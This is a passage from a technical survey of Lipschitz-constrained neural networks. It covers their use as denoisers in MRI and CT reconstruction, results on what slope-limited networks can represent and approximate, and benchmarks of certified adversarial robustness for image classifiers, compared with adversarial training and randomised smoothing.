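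With $\alpha=\|H\|_2=1$, the factor is 9 for $K=0.9$ and 99 for $K=0.99$. A denoiser with orthogonal layers may well have $K=1$, which makes this bound infinite.

In the experiments, the best $\beta$ was always below ½, so the first inequality applied. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for knee MRI from a quarter of the frequencies, with one or 15 receiver coils, and for computed tomography (CT) of the abdomen at the middle of three noise levels. The first row is a standard direct reconstruction without a denoiser. The table omits GroupSort because sorting made it too slow to tune.

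| Activation in the denoiser | MRI, 1 coil | MRI, 15 coils | CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct reconstruction) | 27.55 | 27.71 | 27.05 |
| ReLU | 29.97 | 37.21 | 33.65 |
| Absolute value | 30.61 | 37.81 | 34.19 |
| PReLU | 30.58 | 37.71 | 34.21 |
| Householder | 30.55 | 37.66 | 34.11 |
| Learned spline | 31.54 | 38.68 | 35.15 |

The splines beat the next-best activation by about 0.9 dB in each column, roughly three times their lead in plain denoising, and they did better on every test image. This is the strongest evidence for learned activations under a slope limit, though the CT test images all came from one patient.

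The comparison leaves out denoisers without a Lipschitz limit. Bohra, Perdios and colleagues included such a denoiser in their earlier tests and found that the limit clearly lowered the quality of a ReLU network. Learned splines reduced this drop in quality so much that a three-layer network with splines did better than a nine-layer network with ReLUs.

### Recent applications and alternatives

The trade-off between guaranteed convergence and image quality persists in newer work. *Self-supervised Deep Hyperspectral Inpainting* (2025) fills in missing parts of images that record many wavelengths. Limiting every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 made the reconstruction converge stably and lowered its quality only slightly. For CT with few viewing angles, *Prompting Lipschitz-constrained network for multiple-in-one sparse-view CT reconstruction* (2025) also builds the constraint into the network,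 because it is difficult to prove afterwards that a denoiser satisfies it.

*Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) used ten blurred photographs to test several methods that have convergence proofs, and all the methods converged stably. Some of the tests used a penalty to push the relevant Lipschitz constant below 1, so the proofs' assumptions held only approximately in those tests.

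Other researchers now try to avoid limiting the network's Lipschitz constant. In *Trainable Nonexpansive Denoisers for Contractive Image Reconstruction* (2026), the network only predicts the weights of a linear map, and this map removes the noise. This gave better reconstructions than networks with a global Lipschitz limit. Pritchard and Parhi use the gradient of a convex network as the denoiser. Its structure guarantees convergence regardless of how well it was trained, and they demonstrate the method on MRI and CT. But such a denoiser can have a large Lipschitz constant, so the stability inequalities above do not apply.

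Slope limits are also useful outside imaging. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) plans actions with networks that predict their consequences. The planner repeatedly replaces these networks by linear approximations, and the Lipschitz bound helps to control the resulting error. After every update, the method rescales any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen limit $c$ so that its norm equals $c$. Ducotterd and colleagues rejected this approach, projecting after each update, when training splines. Linear splines would not suit this planner because its convergence proof requires activations without corners. Rounding off a corner over a width $\delta$ keeps the slope within the limit, but the curvature grows like $1/\delta$, so the proof needs more than a bound on the slope.

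## What slope-limited networks can represent

Limiting every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 may put some 1-Lipschitz functions out of the network's reach.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is in itself a weak restriction. Huster, Chiang and Chadha show in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that if examples of two classes are always more than $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ correctly labels every point within $c/2$ of an example. For 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.06 away in Euclidean distance, which would allow correct labels within a radius of about 2. Such a function memorises the data and would probably generalise poorly. But the networks that Huster and colleagues trained with a penalty on the layer-product bound had much smaller certified radii even on the training images, and extra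 layers helped little. Huster and colleagues concluded that the networks were underfitting.

Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions Using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, note that ReLU networks whose overall Lipschitz constant is at most 1 can approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. Any loss of expressive power therefore comes from limiting each layer separately, not from the ReLU alone.

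### Only one piece at full slope

The standard example is the absolute value, $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its two weight matrices each have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the layer-product bound is 2. Dividing both matrices by $\sqrt2$ reduces their norms to 1, which satisfies the limits, but the network then computes $|x|/2$. LipSDP would certify a bound of 1 for the original network, using the same multipliers as for the ramp.

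*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that a scalar network of any depth with spectral norms of at most 1 and monotone 1-Lipschitz activations computes a linear function if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Proposition 3.1 of Neumayer and colleagues shows more precisely that such a network has at most one linear piece on which the gradient has length 1 if its activations are piecewise linear, with slope 1 on a single interval and smaller slopes elsewhere, such as the ReLU.

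To see why, write the gradient as a product,

$$\nabla f(x)^\top=w^\top D_{K-1}W_{K-1}\cdots D_1W_1 ,$$

where $w$ holds the output weights and each diagonal matrix $D_l$ holds the slopes of layer $l$'s activations at $x$, which are 0 or 1 for ReLUs. We multiply from the left. The vector $w$ has length at most 1, and no factor can lengthen it, so a gradient of length 1 requires that no factor shortens it. But $D_{K-1}$ shortens $w$ unless every neuron with a nonzero output weight is switched on. If they are all on, $D_{K-1}$ has no effect, and we can repeat the argument with $w^\top W_{K-1}$ and the layer before. On a full-slope piece, every neuron that affects the output is therefore on, and the network computes one fixed linear function there.

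These networks cannot produce the absolute value, the soft-threshold function or a triangular bump with slopes 1 and −1, because each has two different full-slope pieces. The proposition covers every $\ell_p$ distance except $\ell_1$. In $\ell_1$ the relevant size of a gradient is its largest entry, so switching off one neuron need not reduce it. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has three pieces whose gradients have a largest entry of 1.

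During training, Anil and colleagues saw the same conflict between slope and bending. They trained MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights and a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of at most 10, but the largest slopes they observed in the ReLU network were closer to 8. With tight limits, up to about 10% of its neurons were on for every training image, so these neurons behaved linearly on the training set.

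### How close an approximation can come

Failing to produce $|x|$ exactly would matter little if networks could come arbitrarily close. With one hidden layer they cannot. For $f(x)=\sum_n u_n\,\sigma(w_nx+b_n)$, Neumayer and colleagues use Hölder's inequality to show that

$$\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(f)\le\sum_n|u_n|\,|w_n|\,\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(\sigma)\le\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(\sigma)$$

under weight limits in any $\ell_p$ norm. A hidden layer of ReLUs therefore has a TV(2) of at most 1, however wide it is. It cannot replace a learned spline whose TV(2) exceeds 1.

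This implies an error of at least ¼ when approximating $|x|$ between −1 and 1. Suppose $f$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $|x|$ on this interval. Its average slope is at most $-(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the left of 0 and at least $1-2\varepsilon$ to the right, so its TV(2) is at least $2(1-2\varepsilon)$. Since TV(2) cannot exceed 1, $\varepsilon$ is at least ¼. The function $|x|/2+\tfrac14$ attains this minimum.

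If the weight limits use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so that the absolute weights in every row sum to at most 1, additional layers do not reduce the error at all. Huster and colleagues prove this kind of limit with a quantity they call intrinsic variability, which adds the sizes of the two outermost slopes to TV(2):

$$I(f)=\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}(f)+|f'(-\infty)|+|f'(\infty)| .$$

The intrinsic variability is 2 for the identity and the ReLU, and 4 for $|x|$. If the input moves along a straight line and no coordinate changes at a rate above 1, each coordinate has an intrinsic variability of at most 2. A weighted sum of the coordinates also has an intrinsic variability of at most 2, because the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1.

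Applying a ReLU also keeps the function within this bound. Where a curve dips below zero and comes back, its slope has to change from negative to positive. The ReLU replaces the dip with a flat piece, so the slope stops at zero on the way, which adds nothing to the total change. If the curve goes below zero and stays there, the outermost slope becomes zero, which offsets the change in slope at the new corner.

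So $I(f)\le2$ and TV(2) is at most 2 at every depth. The absolute value meets the TV(2) bound, since its TV(2) is exactly 2, but its intrinsic variability is 4, twice the limit. An approximation to it with error $\varepsilon$ has $I(f)\ge4(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the smallest possible error is again ¼.

Huster and colleagues add that the result also limits networks with bounded spectral norms, because a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its $\ell_\infty$ norm. This inequality fails for the column $(1,1)^\top$, which has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. Even if the inequality were true, the spectral bound would be the looser constraint, so the result would not carry over to it.

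### Folding a line three times

Activations that can slope downwards at full speed escape the limit. Neumayer and colleagues compose shifted absolute values,

$$\sigma_k(x)=|x|-2^{-k},\qquad F_m=\sigma_m\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1 .$$

The absolute value folds the graph upwards wherever it crosses zero, and subtracting $2^{-k}$ lowers it so that every piece crosses zero again. Each step therefore doubles the number of pieces.

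| Function | Knots | Pieces | TV(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $F_2$ | 0, ±½ | 4 | 6 |
| $F_3$ | 0, ±¼, ±½, ±¾ | 8 | 14 |

Between −¾ and ¾, $F_3$ zigzags between heights of −⅛ and ⅛. All its slopes are 1 or −1, so each of its seven knots adds 2 to its TV(2), for a total of 14. In general, the TV(2) of $F_m$ is $2(2^m-1)$. The network needs only one neuron per layer, with a weight of 1, and its Lipschitz constant stays at 1. A training penalty on the TV(2) of the activations would add only 2 per layer, or 6 for $F_3$.

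In $\ell_\infty$, a ReLU network needs a layer-product bound of at least 8 to represent the same function. The function's intrinsic variability is $14+2=16$, and a ReLU network with a layer-product bound of $k$ can reach at most $2k$. Replacing each absolute value with two ReLUs gives a bound of exactly 8, because each replacement doubles the bound. The certified radii would then be an eighth of those computed from the function's true Lipschitz constant.

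### Three linear regions are enough

If depth creates pieces this quickly, the individual activations can be simple. In Theorem 4.3, Neumayer and colleagues consider networks whose weight matrices have an $\ell_p$ norm of at most 1 and whose activations each act on a single neuron. They prove that such networks with three-region, 1-Lipschitz linear splines as activations can approximate everything that those with arbitrary 1-Lipschitz activations can.

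The main step is to write any 1-Lipschitz linear spline as a composition of 1-Lipschitz splines with at most three regions. Take a curve $g$ with $g(0)=0$, knots at 0, 1, 3 and 4, and slopes 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1. Its heights at the knots are 0, −1, 1 and 0. At $x=3$ it is higher than anywhere to the left, so we can cut it there:

- $g_1$ follows $g$ up to $x=3$ and then keeps rising with slope 1.
- $g_2$ leaves every value up to 1 unchanged, falls from 1 to 0 between 1 and 2, and then rises with slope 1.

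Then $g=g_2\circ g_1$, which writes a function with five regions as a composition of two functions with three regions each. To the left of 3, $g_1$ is at most 1, and $g_2$ leaves such values unchanged, so $g=g_1$ there. To the right of 3, $g_1$ exceeds 1, and $g_2$ maps its output to the values of $g$. For example, $g_1(4)=2$ and $g_2(2)=0$, so $g(4)=0$.

Other curves need preparation before they can be cut. If an outer piece is flatter than slope 1, one extra three-region function does the flattening. If the curve has no suitable place to cut, reflecting part of its graph creates one, and another simple function undoes the reflection. Each cut leaves curves with fewer regions, so the process ends.

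To build the network, we approximate each activation by a linear spline over the range of its inputs, factor the spline, and give every factor its own layer whose weight matrix is the identity. Later layers are 1-Lipschitz, so they cannot magnify the approximation errors.

The network needs these extra layers because its activations are simpler. A composition of $n$ three-region functions has at most $3^n$ regions, so replacing a spline with 50 regions takes at least four layers, and the factoring in the proof can take many more. The representer theorem of Ducotterd and colleagues requires no extra layers, but the number of regions can grow with the number of training examples.

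### Sorting neurons

Anil and colleagues introduced GroupSort, an activation that only reorders values within groups, so a gradient passing backwards through it keeps the same $\ell_p$ norm for every $p$. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin because it returns the larger value and then the smaller one.

In Euclidean distance, MaxMin amounts to an absolute value between two orthogonal matrices. Neumayer and colleagues write it as

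$$\mathrm{MaxMin}(x)=W\,\sigma(Wx),\qquad W=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma(z)=\begin{pmatrix}z_1\\|z_2|\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $W$ rotates and reflects the plane, $\sigma$ folds it along one axis, and multiplying by $W$ again undoes the first multiplication. For example, the input $(1,5)$ becomes $(6,-4)/\sqrt2$, then $(6,4)/\sqrt2$, then $(5,1)$. Conversely, applying MaxMin to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$ and multiplying the result by the row $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ gives $|x|$. All these matrices have spectral norm 1, so under spectral-norm limits a spline network can compute any function that a GroupSort network can. This construction fails under $\ell_\infty$ limits because the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $W$ is $\sqrt2$.

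Larger sorting groups don't expand what a network can represent in principle, since repeated MaxMin layers can sort any list by swapping neighbours, but they can make a large difference at a fixed depth. Anil and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance is exactly 1 and for which the best 1-Lipschitz function is made of circular cones. They then trained networks to estimate that distance.

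| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sorting the whole layer suits cones especially well. Anil and colleagues report that it is often harder to train than MaxMin.

### Universality depends on the norm

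A family of networks is universal if it can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Anil and colleagues proved the first universality result for norm-limited networks. They showed that a family of scalar 1-Lipschitz functions is universal if it contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members and if, for any two points and any two values the Lipschitz limit allows at them, some member takes those values at those points.

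A single linear layer provides the second property. For the first, we run two networks side by side, stacking their first weight matrices, and apply MaxMin to their outputs. Stacking does not change the largest row norm, but it can raise the spectral norm from 1 to $\sqrt2$. The theorem therefore limits the rows of the first matrix according to the chosen input distance and requires all later matrices to have an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1. With these limits, GroupSort networks are universal for scalar functions in every $\ell_p$ distance, including the Euclidean one.

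The same approach works for several outputs if distances are measured in $\ell_\infty$. In Euclidean distance, it bounds the Lipschitz constant of each output separately, so the constant of a network with $m$ outputs can be as large as $\sqrt m$. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) uses GroupSort networks to solve differential equations and allows this factor.

Most 1-Lipschitz networks limit the spectral norm of every matrix instead. Whether networks under that limit are universal was left open by Anil and colleagues for GroupSort and by Neumayer and colleagues for splines. In November 2026, Goujon proved that even plain ReLU networks are universal under it, with any number of inputs and outputs. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument.

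The proof reduces the problem to finitely many inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$, and moves all the points together from $(x_i,0)$ to $(0,y_i)$. This is a right-angle turn, split into $J$ small ones. Each small turn is a proximal map, a generalised projection that long sequences of ReLU layers can approximate. A proximal map that turns the difference between two points by an angle $\theta$ must also shrink it, to at most $\cos\theta$ times its length. A single right-angle turn would therefore destroy all differences, but $J$ small turns keep a share of

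$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2J}\right)^{J} .$$

A network keeps half of the full slope with two turns, 88% with ten and 99% with 125. Deep ReLU networks can therefore approximate $|x|$ as closely as desired, with slopes such as −0.99 and 0.99, even though at most one of their pieces can have full slope.

Goujon's theorem also answers the older questions, since it implies that the ReLU, linear splines and GroupSort are all universal under spectral-norm limits. The ReLU is itself a linear spline with two regions, and *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that GroupSort can reproduce it. Sorting the pair $(x,0)$ puts $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ first, and adding a zero to the input does not change any spectral norm.

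| Activation | Spectral norms at most 1 | $\ell_\infty$ norms at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Universal | Not universal |
| GroupSort | Universal | Universal |
| Three-region splines | Universal | Unproved |

The proof rotates coordinates, and a rotation can have an $\ell_\infty$ norm above 1, so the proof does not carry over to the right-hand column. It also does not limit the network's width or depth, or show that training would find suitable weights.

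### ReLUs with skip connections

A skip connection lets ReLU networks fold exactly. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

$$x\mapsto x-2W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad\|W\|_2\le1 .$$

The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, although adding the constants of its two branches gives a bound of $1+2=3$. Between any two inputs, the layer acts like the matrix $I-2W^\top DW$, where $D$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of $W^\top DW$ also lie between 0 and 1, so those of the whole matrix lie between −1 and 1. Where an eigenvalue is −1, the matrix reflects the corresponding direction without shortening it, which a ReLU alone cannot do. With $W=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $b=0$, the layer is exactly MaxMin, so a network with one such layer can produce $|x|$.

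Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate every scalar function that is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. Their first theorem is restricted to networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, but puts no norm limit on the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layers. Existing implementations limit that matrix to norm 1, so the theorem does not cover them.

A second theorem avoids this problem. It sets explicit limits on all weights, adds linear maps between the layers and fixes the width at $d+3$ for $d$ inputs, or 787 neurons for an MNIST image. The proof uses the fact that every piecewise-linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions. The network computes the minima one after another, using two neurons to compare values, one to store the largest minimum so far and $d$ to store the input. A function with more pieces therefore needs more layers but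 no more width. For several outputs, Goujon's theorem is stronger because the corresponding result here allows networks that are not 1-Lipschitz, although Goujon's theorem limits neither width nor depth.

Skip connections also help in practice. Brau and colleagues describe two popular designs, CPL and SLL, that use layers of this kind, and cite a comparison in which the skip connection improved performance.

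### Learned or fixed activations

Networks under spectral-norm limits therefore don't need learned activations to be universal, but learning them can reduce network size. One neuron with a 32-piece spline can compute the 32-piece zigzag $F_5$, as can five absolute-value neurons in a row. A plain ReLU network under these limits can only approximate it.

The absolute value is a strong fixed choice because it folds its input with slopes of exactly −1 and 1 and adds no parameters. The image classifier LipNeXt uses it. However, a neuron with this activation folds its signal unless its bias is large enough to keep all its inputs on one side of the corner. A learned spline can instead stay linear, as most activations did in the denoisers of Ducotterd and colleagues.

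Those denoisers still outperformed the ones with absolute-value activations. Universality cannot explain the difference, since absolute-value networks can approximate the same functions if they are large enough. The splines either make better use of eight layers or are easier to train, and the experiments do not show which.

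## Does lower sensitivity make networks robust?

With enough layers, networks limited to a Lipschitz constant of 1 can closely approximate any function within that limit. Whether a trained network resists attack is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether the claim is that a small constant guarantees robustness, that robustness requires a small constant, or that training under a limit makes networks harder to fool.

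The guarantee depends on the size of the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant. As with the linear classifier, dividing all scores by 10 divides both by 10, so the certified radii do not change.

A classifier can also be robust without a small Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two training points from different classes and a function that jumps from one value to another halfway between them. If the points are 0 and 1 on a line, either can move by any distance less than ½ without changing the function's output, and no classifier can allow a larger distance for both. But the jump means that the function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

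The smooth score $x-\tfrac12$ makes the same decisions, with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a certified radius of exactly ½ at both points. Brau and colleagues describe the general version for two classes, which uses the signed distance to the decision boundary as the score, so the certified radius equals the true distance. A large constant is therefore weak evidence of how robust a classifier's decisions are, and shows only that the score is a poor tool for certifying them.

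The claim about training has to be tested experimentally. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers under different limits $L$ and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. All distances in the table are Euclidean. The last row uses adversarial training, which means training on images that an attack has already altered.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, radius 0.5 | Certified robust accuracy, radius 0.141 |
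|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 92.95% | 0.28% | – |
| $L=128$ | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| $L=32$ | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| $L=16$ | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| $L=4$ | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| $L=1$ | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| Adversarial training | 86.99% | 61.88% | – |

Even the loosest limit raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to a third, although the limited networks also had a somewhat different architecture. Tightening the limit from 4 to 1 made the network less robust, because it then misclassified too many unaltered images. At $L=128$, the certificate guarantees almost none of the measured robustness.

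Rescaling the scores does not change the predicted class, but $L$ still matters during training because the loss depends on the absolute size of the scores.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Benchmarks usually use a certified radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.2 to be certified at that radius, which with two classes corresponds to a probability of only 55%.

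The hinge loss asks for the required margin directly. For a target radius $\varepsilon$ it is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon-M\bigr),$$

where $M$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The loss is zero once the network classifies the example correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$.

Offset cross-entropy is a smooth alternative. It subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature $t$, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by $t$. With two classes, raising the margin reduces this loss at the rate

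$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(M-m)/t}} .$$

For an example that already has a margin of 0.2, the rate is 0.45 with $m=0$ and $t=1$. This is close to the 0.5 of an example on the decision boundary, so both still influence training. With $t=1/32$ the rate drops to 0.0017, and the example has almost no influence. Training then depends mostly on misclassified examples, which helps accuracy but leaves margins small. Setting $m=0.2$ brings the rate back to 0.5. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower accuracy on unaltered images.

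GloRo turns certification into a classification problem. It adds an abstention class whose score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.141$, a top score of 1.0 and a runner-up score of 0.9 give the abstention class a score of 1.1, so the prediction is not certified. If the runner-up scores 0.7, the abstention class gets 0.9 and the prediction is certified. A later loss called EMMA adapts the offset to each example, so that training enforces the large margin mainly against the closest competing class.

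A network with a limited Lipschitz constant cannot enlarge every margin at once. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore criticise an earlier loss that rewards extra margin on every correctly classified example, however large the margin already is. They multiply the offset cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\beta=2$, an example at $p=0.9$ gets a weight of 0.01 and one at $p=0.5$ a weight of 0.25. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the loss they criticise and 0.284 with their own. The loss they criticise also spread the radii more widely.

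### Temperature as a Lipschitz scale

Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/32 multiplies them by 32, which turns a 1-Lipschitz network into a 32-Lipschitz one. Chiron and colleagues therefore drop the temperature from the loss and adjust $L$ instead. They choose $L$ using calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a network assigns to its predictions and how often those predictions are correct. A well-calibrated network is correct on about 80% of the images it classifies with a probability of 80%.

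The usual way to correct a badly calibrated network is to divide its scores by a constant $T$ after training. $T$ is fitted on held-out images and is greater than 1 for an overconfident network. Dividing the scores cannot improve robustness because it leaves every certified radius unchanged. LiST, the paper's training method, instead computes $T$ after every pass through the data and changes the Lipschitz limit from $L$ to $L/T$ for the next pass. For example, an overconfident network with $L=40$ and $T=1.1$ continues with a limit of 36.4. On CIFAR-10 the limit settled near 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 changed the result by less than 3%.

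The best-calibrated network trained under a fixed limit had $L\approx32$. Training a 1-Lipschitz network and rescaling it afterwards does not give this value, because the best rescaling factor was about 1.85. The looser limit lets training find a different and more accurate function.

Choosing $L$ by calibration does not produce the most robust network. LiST without an offset reached 86.6% accuracy, 43.3% accuracy under attack and 34.5% certified accuracy, while an ablation with the same final limit reached only 25.8% certified accuracy. With an offset of 3, the three figures were 76.9%, 53.0% and 63.1%, close to those for a fixed $L=4$. LiST did improve calibration, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.2 percentage points instead of 13.5. It therefore replaces a search over $L$ but hardly improves the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

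### Certified accuracy on standard benchmarks

Larger networks certify considerably more. BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, builds its weight matrices as

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top .$$

This matrix reverses every vector in the span of the columns of $V$ and leaves vectors perpendicular to that span unchanged, so it is orthogonal for every $V$ with independent columns. The formula needs no iteration that could stop too early.

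LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps its matrices orthogonal during each training step. It multiplies each matrix by the exponential of a small matrix $A$ with $A^\top=-A$, and such an exponential is always orthogonal. Since $A$ is small, the first few terms of the exponential's power series, such as $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$, are usually enough. The small errors from omitting the other terms add up, so the program resets all singular values to 1 after each pass through the data.

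LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly flip its sign. They therefore shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mix the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

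The activation, $\beta$-Abs, takes the absolute value in a share $\beta$ of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. The best share was three quarters. Taking the absolute value in every channel gave a certified accuracy 0.7 percentage points lower.

The table gives certified robust accuracy at two Euclidean radii. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.424 |
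|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
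| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | – |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy only half a percentage point higher than that of a BRONet trained with synthetic images, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. LipNeXt's lead in ordinary accuracy is larger. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 1, and the one with 2 billion parameters reached 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. They compare it with an older network that reached 14.2% certified accuracy but had only 51 million parameters. Brau and colleagues name no newer certified image classifier in their October 2026 tutorial.

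These radii are small for large images. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean distance of 0.141 changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level, and a distance of 1 changes it by about two thirds of a grey level. LipNeXt also trains in a 16-bit number format, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic. The false certificates that Murray constructed exploited the same difference between exact and rounded numbers.

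### Why standard attention has no global bound

LipNeXt uses design ideas from transformers, the networks behind today's language models, but leaves out self-attention, their central operation. Self-attention replaces each token, or element of a sequence, with a weighted average of all tokens. The weights come from a softmax over products of tokens, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

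The simplest case shows why this rules out a global bound. Let each token be a single number and all weight matrices equal 1. The output for the first token is then

$$\sum_j p_jx_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{x_1x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_1x_k}} .$$

For the tokens $0$, $s$ and $-s$, all three weights are ⅓ and the output is 0. A small increase in the first token shifts weight from $-s$ to $s$, and the output changes at the rate $(1+2s^2)/3$. This rate is 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

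One fix replaces attention's dot products with negative squared distances between tokens, but the resulting bound gets worse as sequences get longer. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity and also changes the normalisation layers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

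Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, but it outperformed the Lipschitz-limited networks of Chiron and colleagues under the same attack. At radius 0.5, the adversarially trained network had 61.9% accuracy, almost nine points more than the best LiST network, and it was ten points more accurate on unaltered images. The 61.9% is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite 74% for CIFAR-10, but that result is for $\ell_\infty$ distance, so it is not comparable.

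Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee, though a probabilistic one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary network and returns the most frequent answer. If the top two classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under the noise, the certified Euclidean radius is

$$\frac\sigma2\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

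where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

This certificate is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any original network. The gap between two such scores therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the gap by $2/\sigma$ gives the formula. Because the bound holds for any network, smoothing also works for transformers.

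The exact probabilities are unknown, so a program has to estimate them from samples. This takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, according to Hu and colleagues, while a Lipschitz network needs only one. They note that most tests of the sampling method therefore cover at most 1,000 images, and that the usual settings allow a false certificate in up to 0.1% of cases.

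Published results rarely use the same radii, but some can still be compared because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifiers in an ablation from *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) certified at most 55.2% at radius 0.25 and 48.4% at 0.5. The smaller LipNeXt certified 59.2% at 0.282, so its accuracy at 0.25 is at least that high and exceeds that of the smoothed classifiers. They do better at 0.5, since LipNeXt certified only 45.9% at 0.424. The smoothed classifiers all used $\sigma=0.5$, and less noise might have raised their certified accuracy at 0.25.

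Newer smoothing methods remove the noise before classifying the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models as highly effective denoisers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) used one to reach 92.0% certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25, about four times the 0.3 at which Tobler and colleagues certified their MNIST network.

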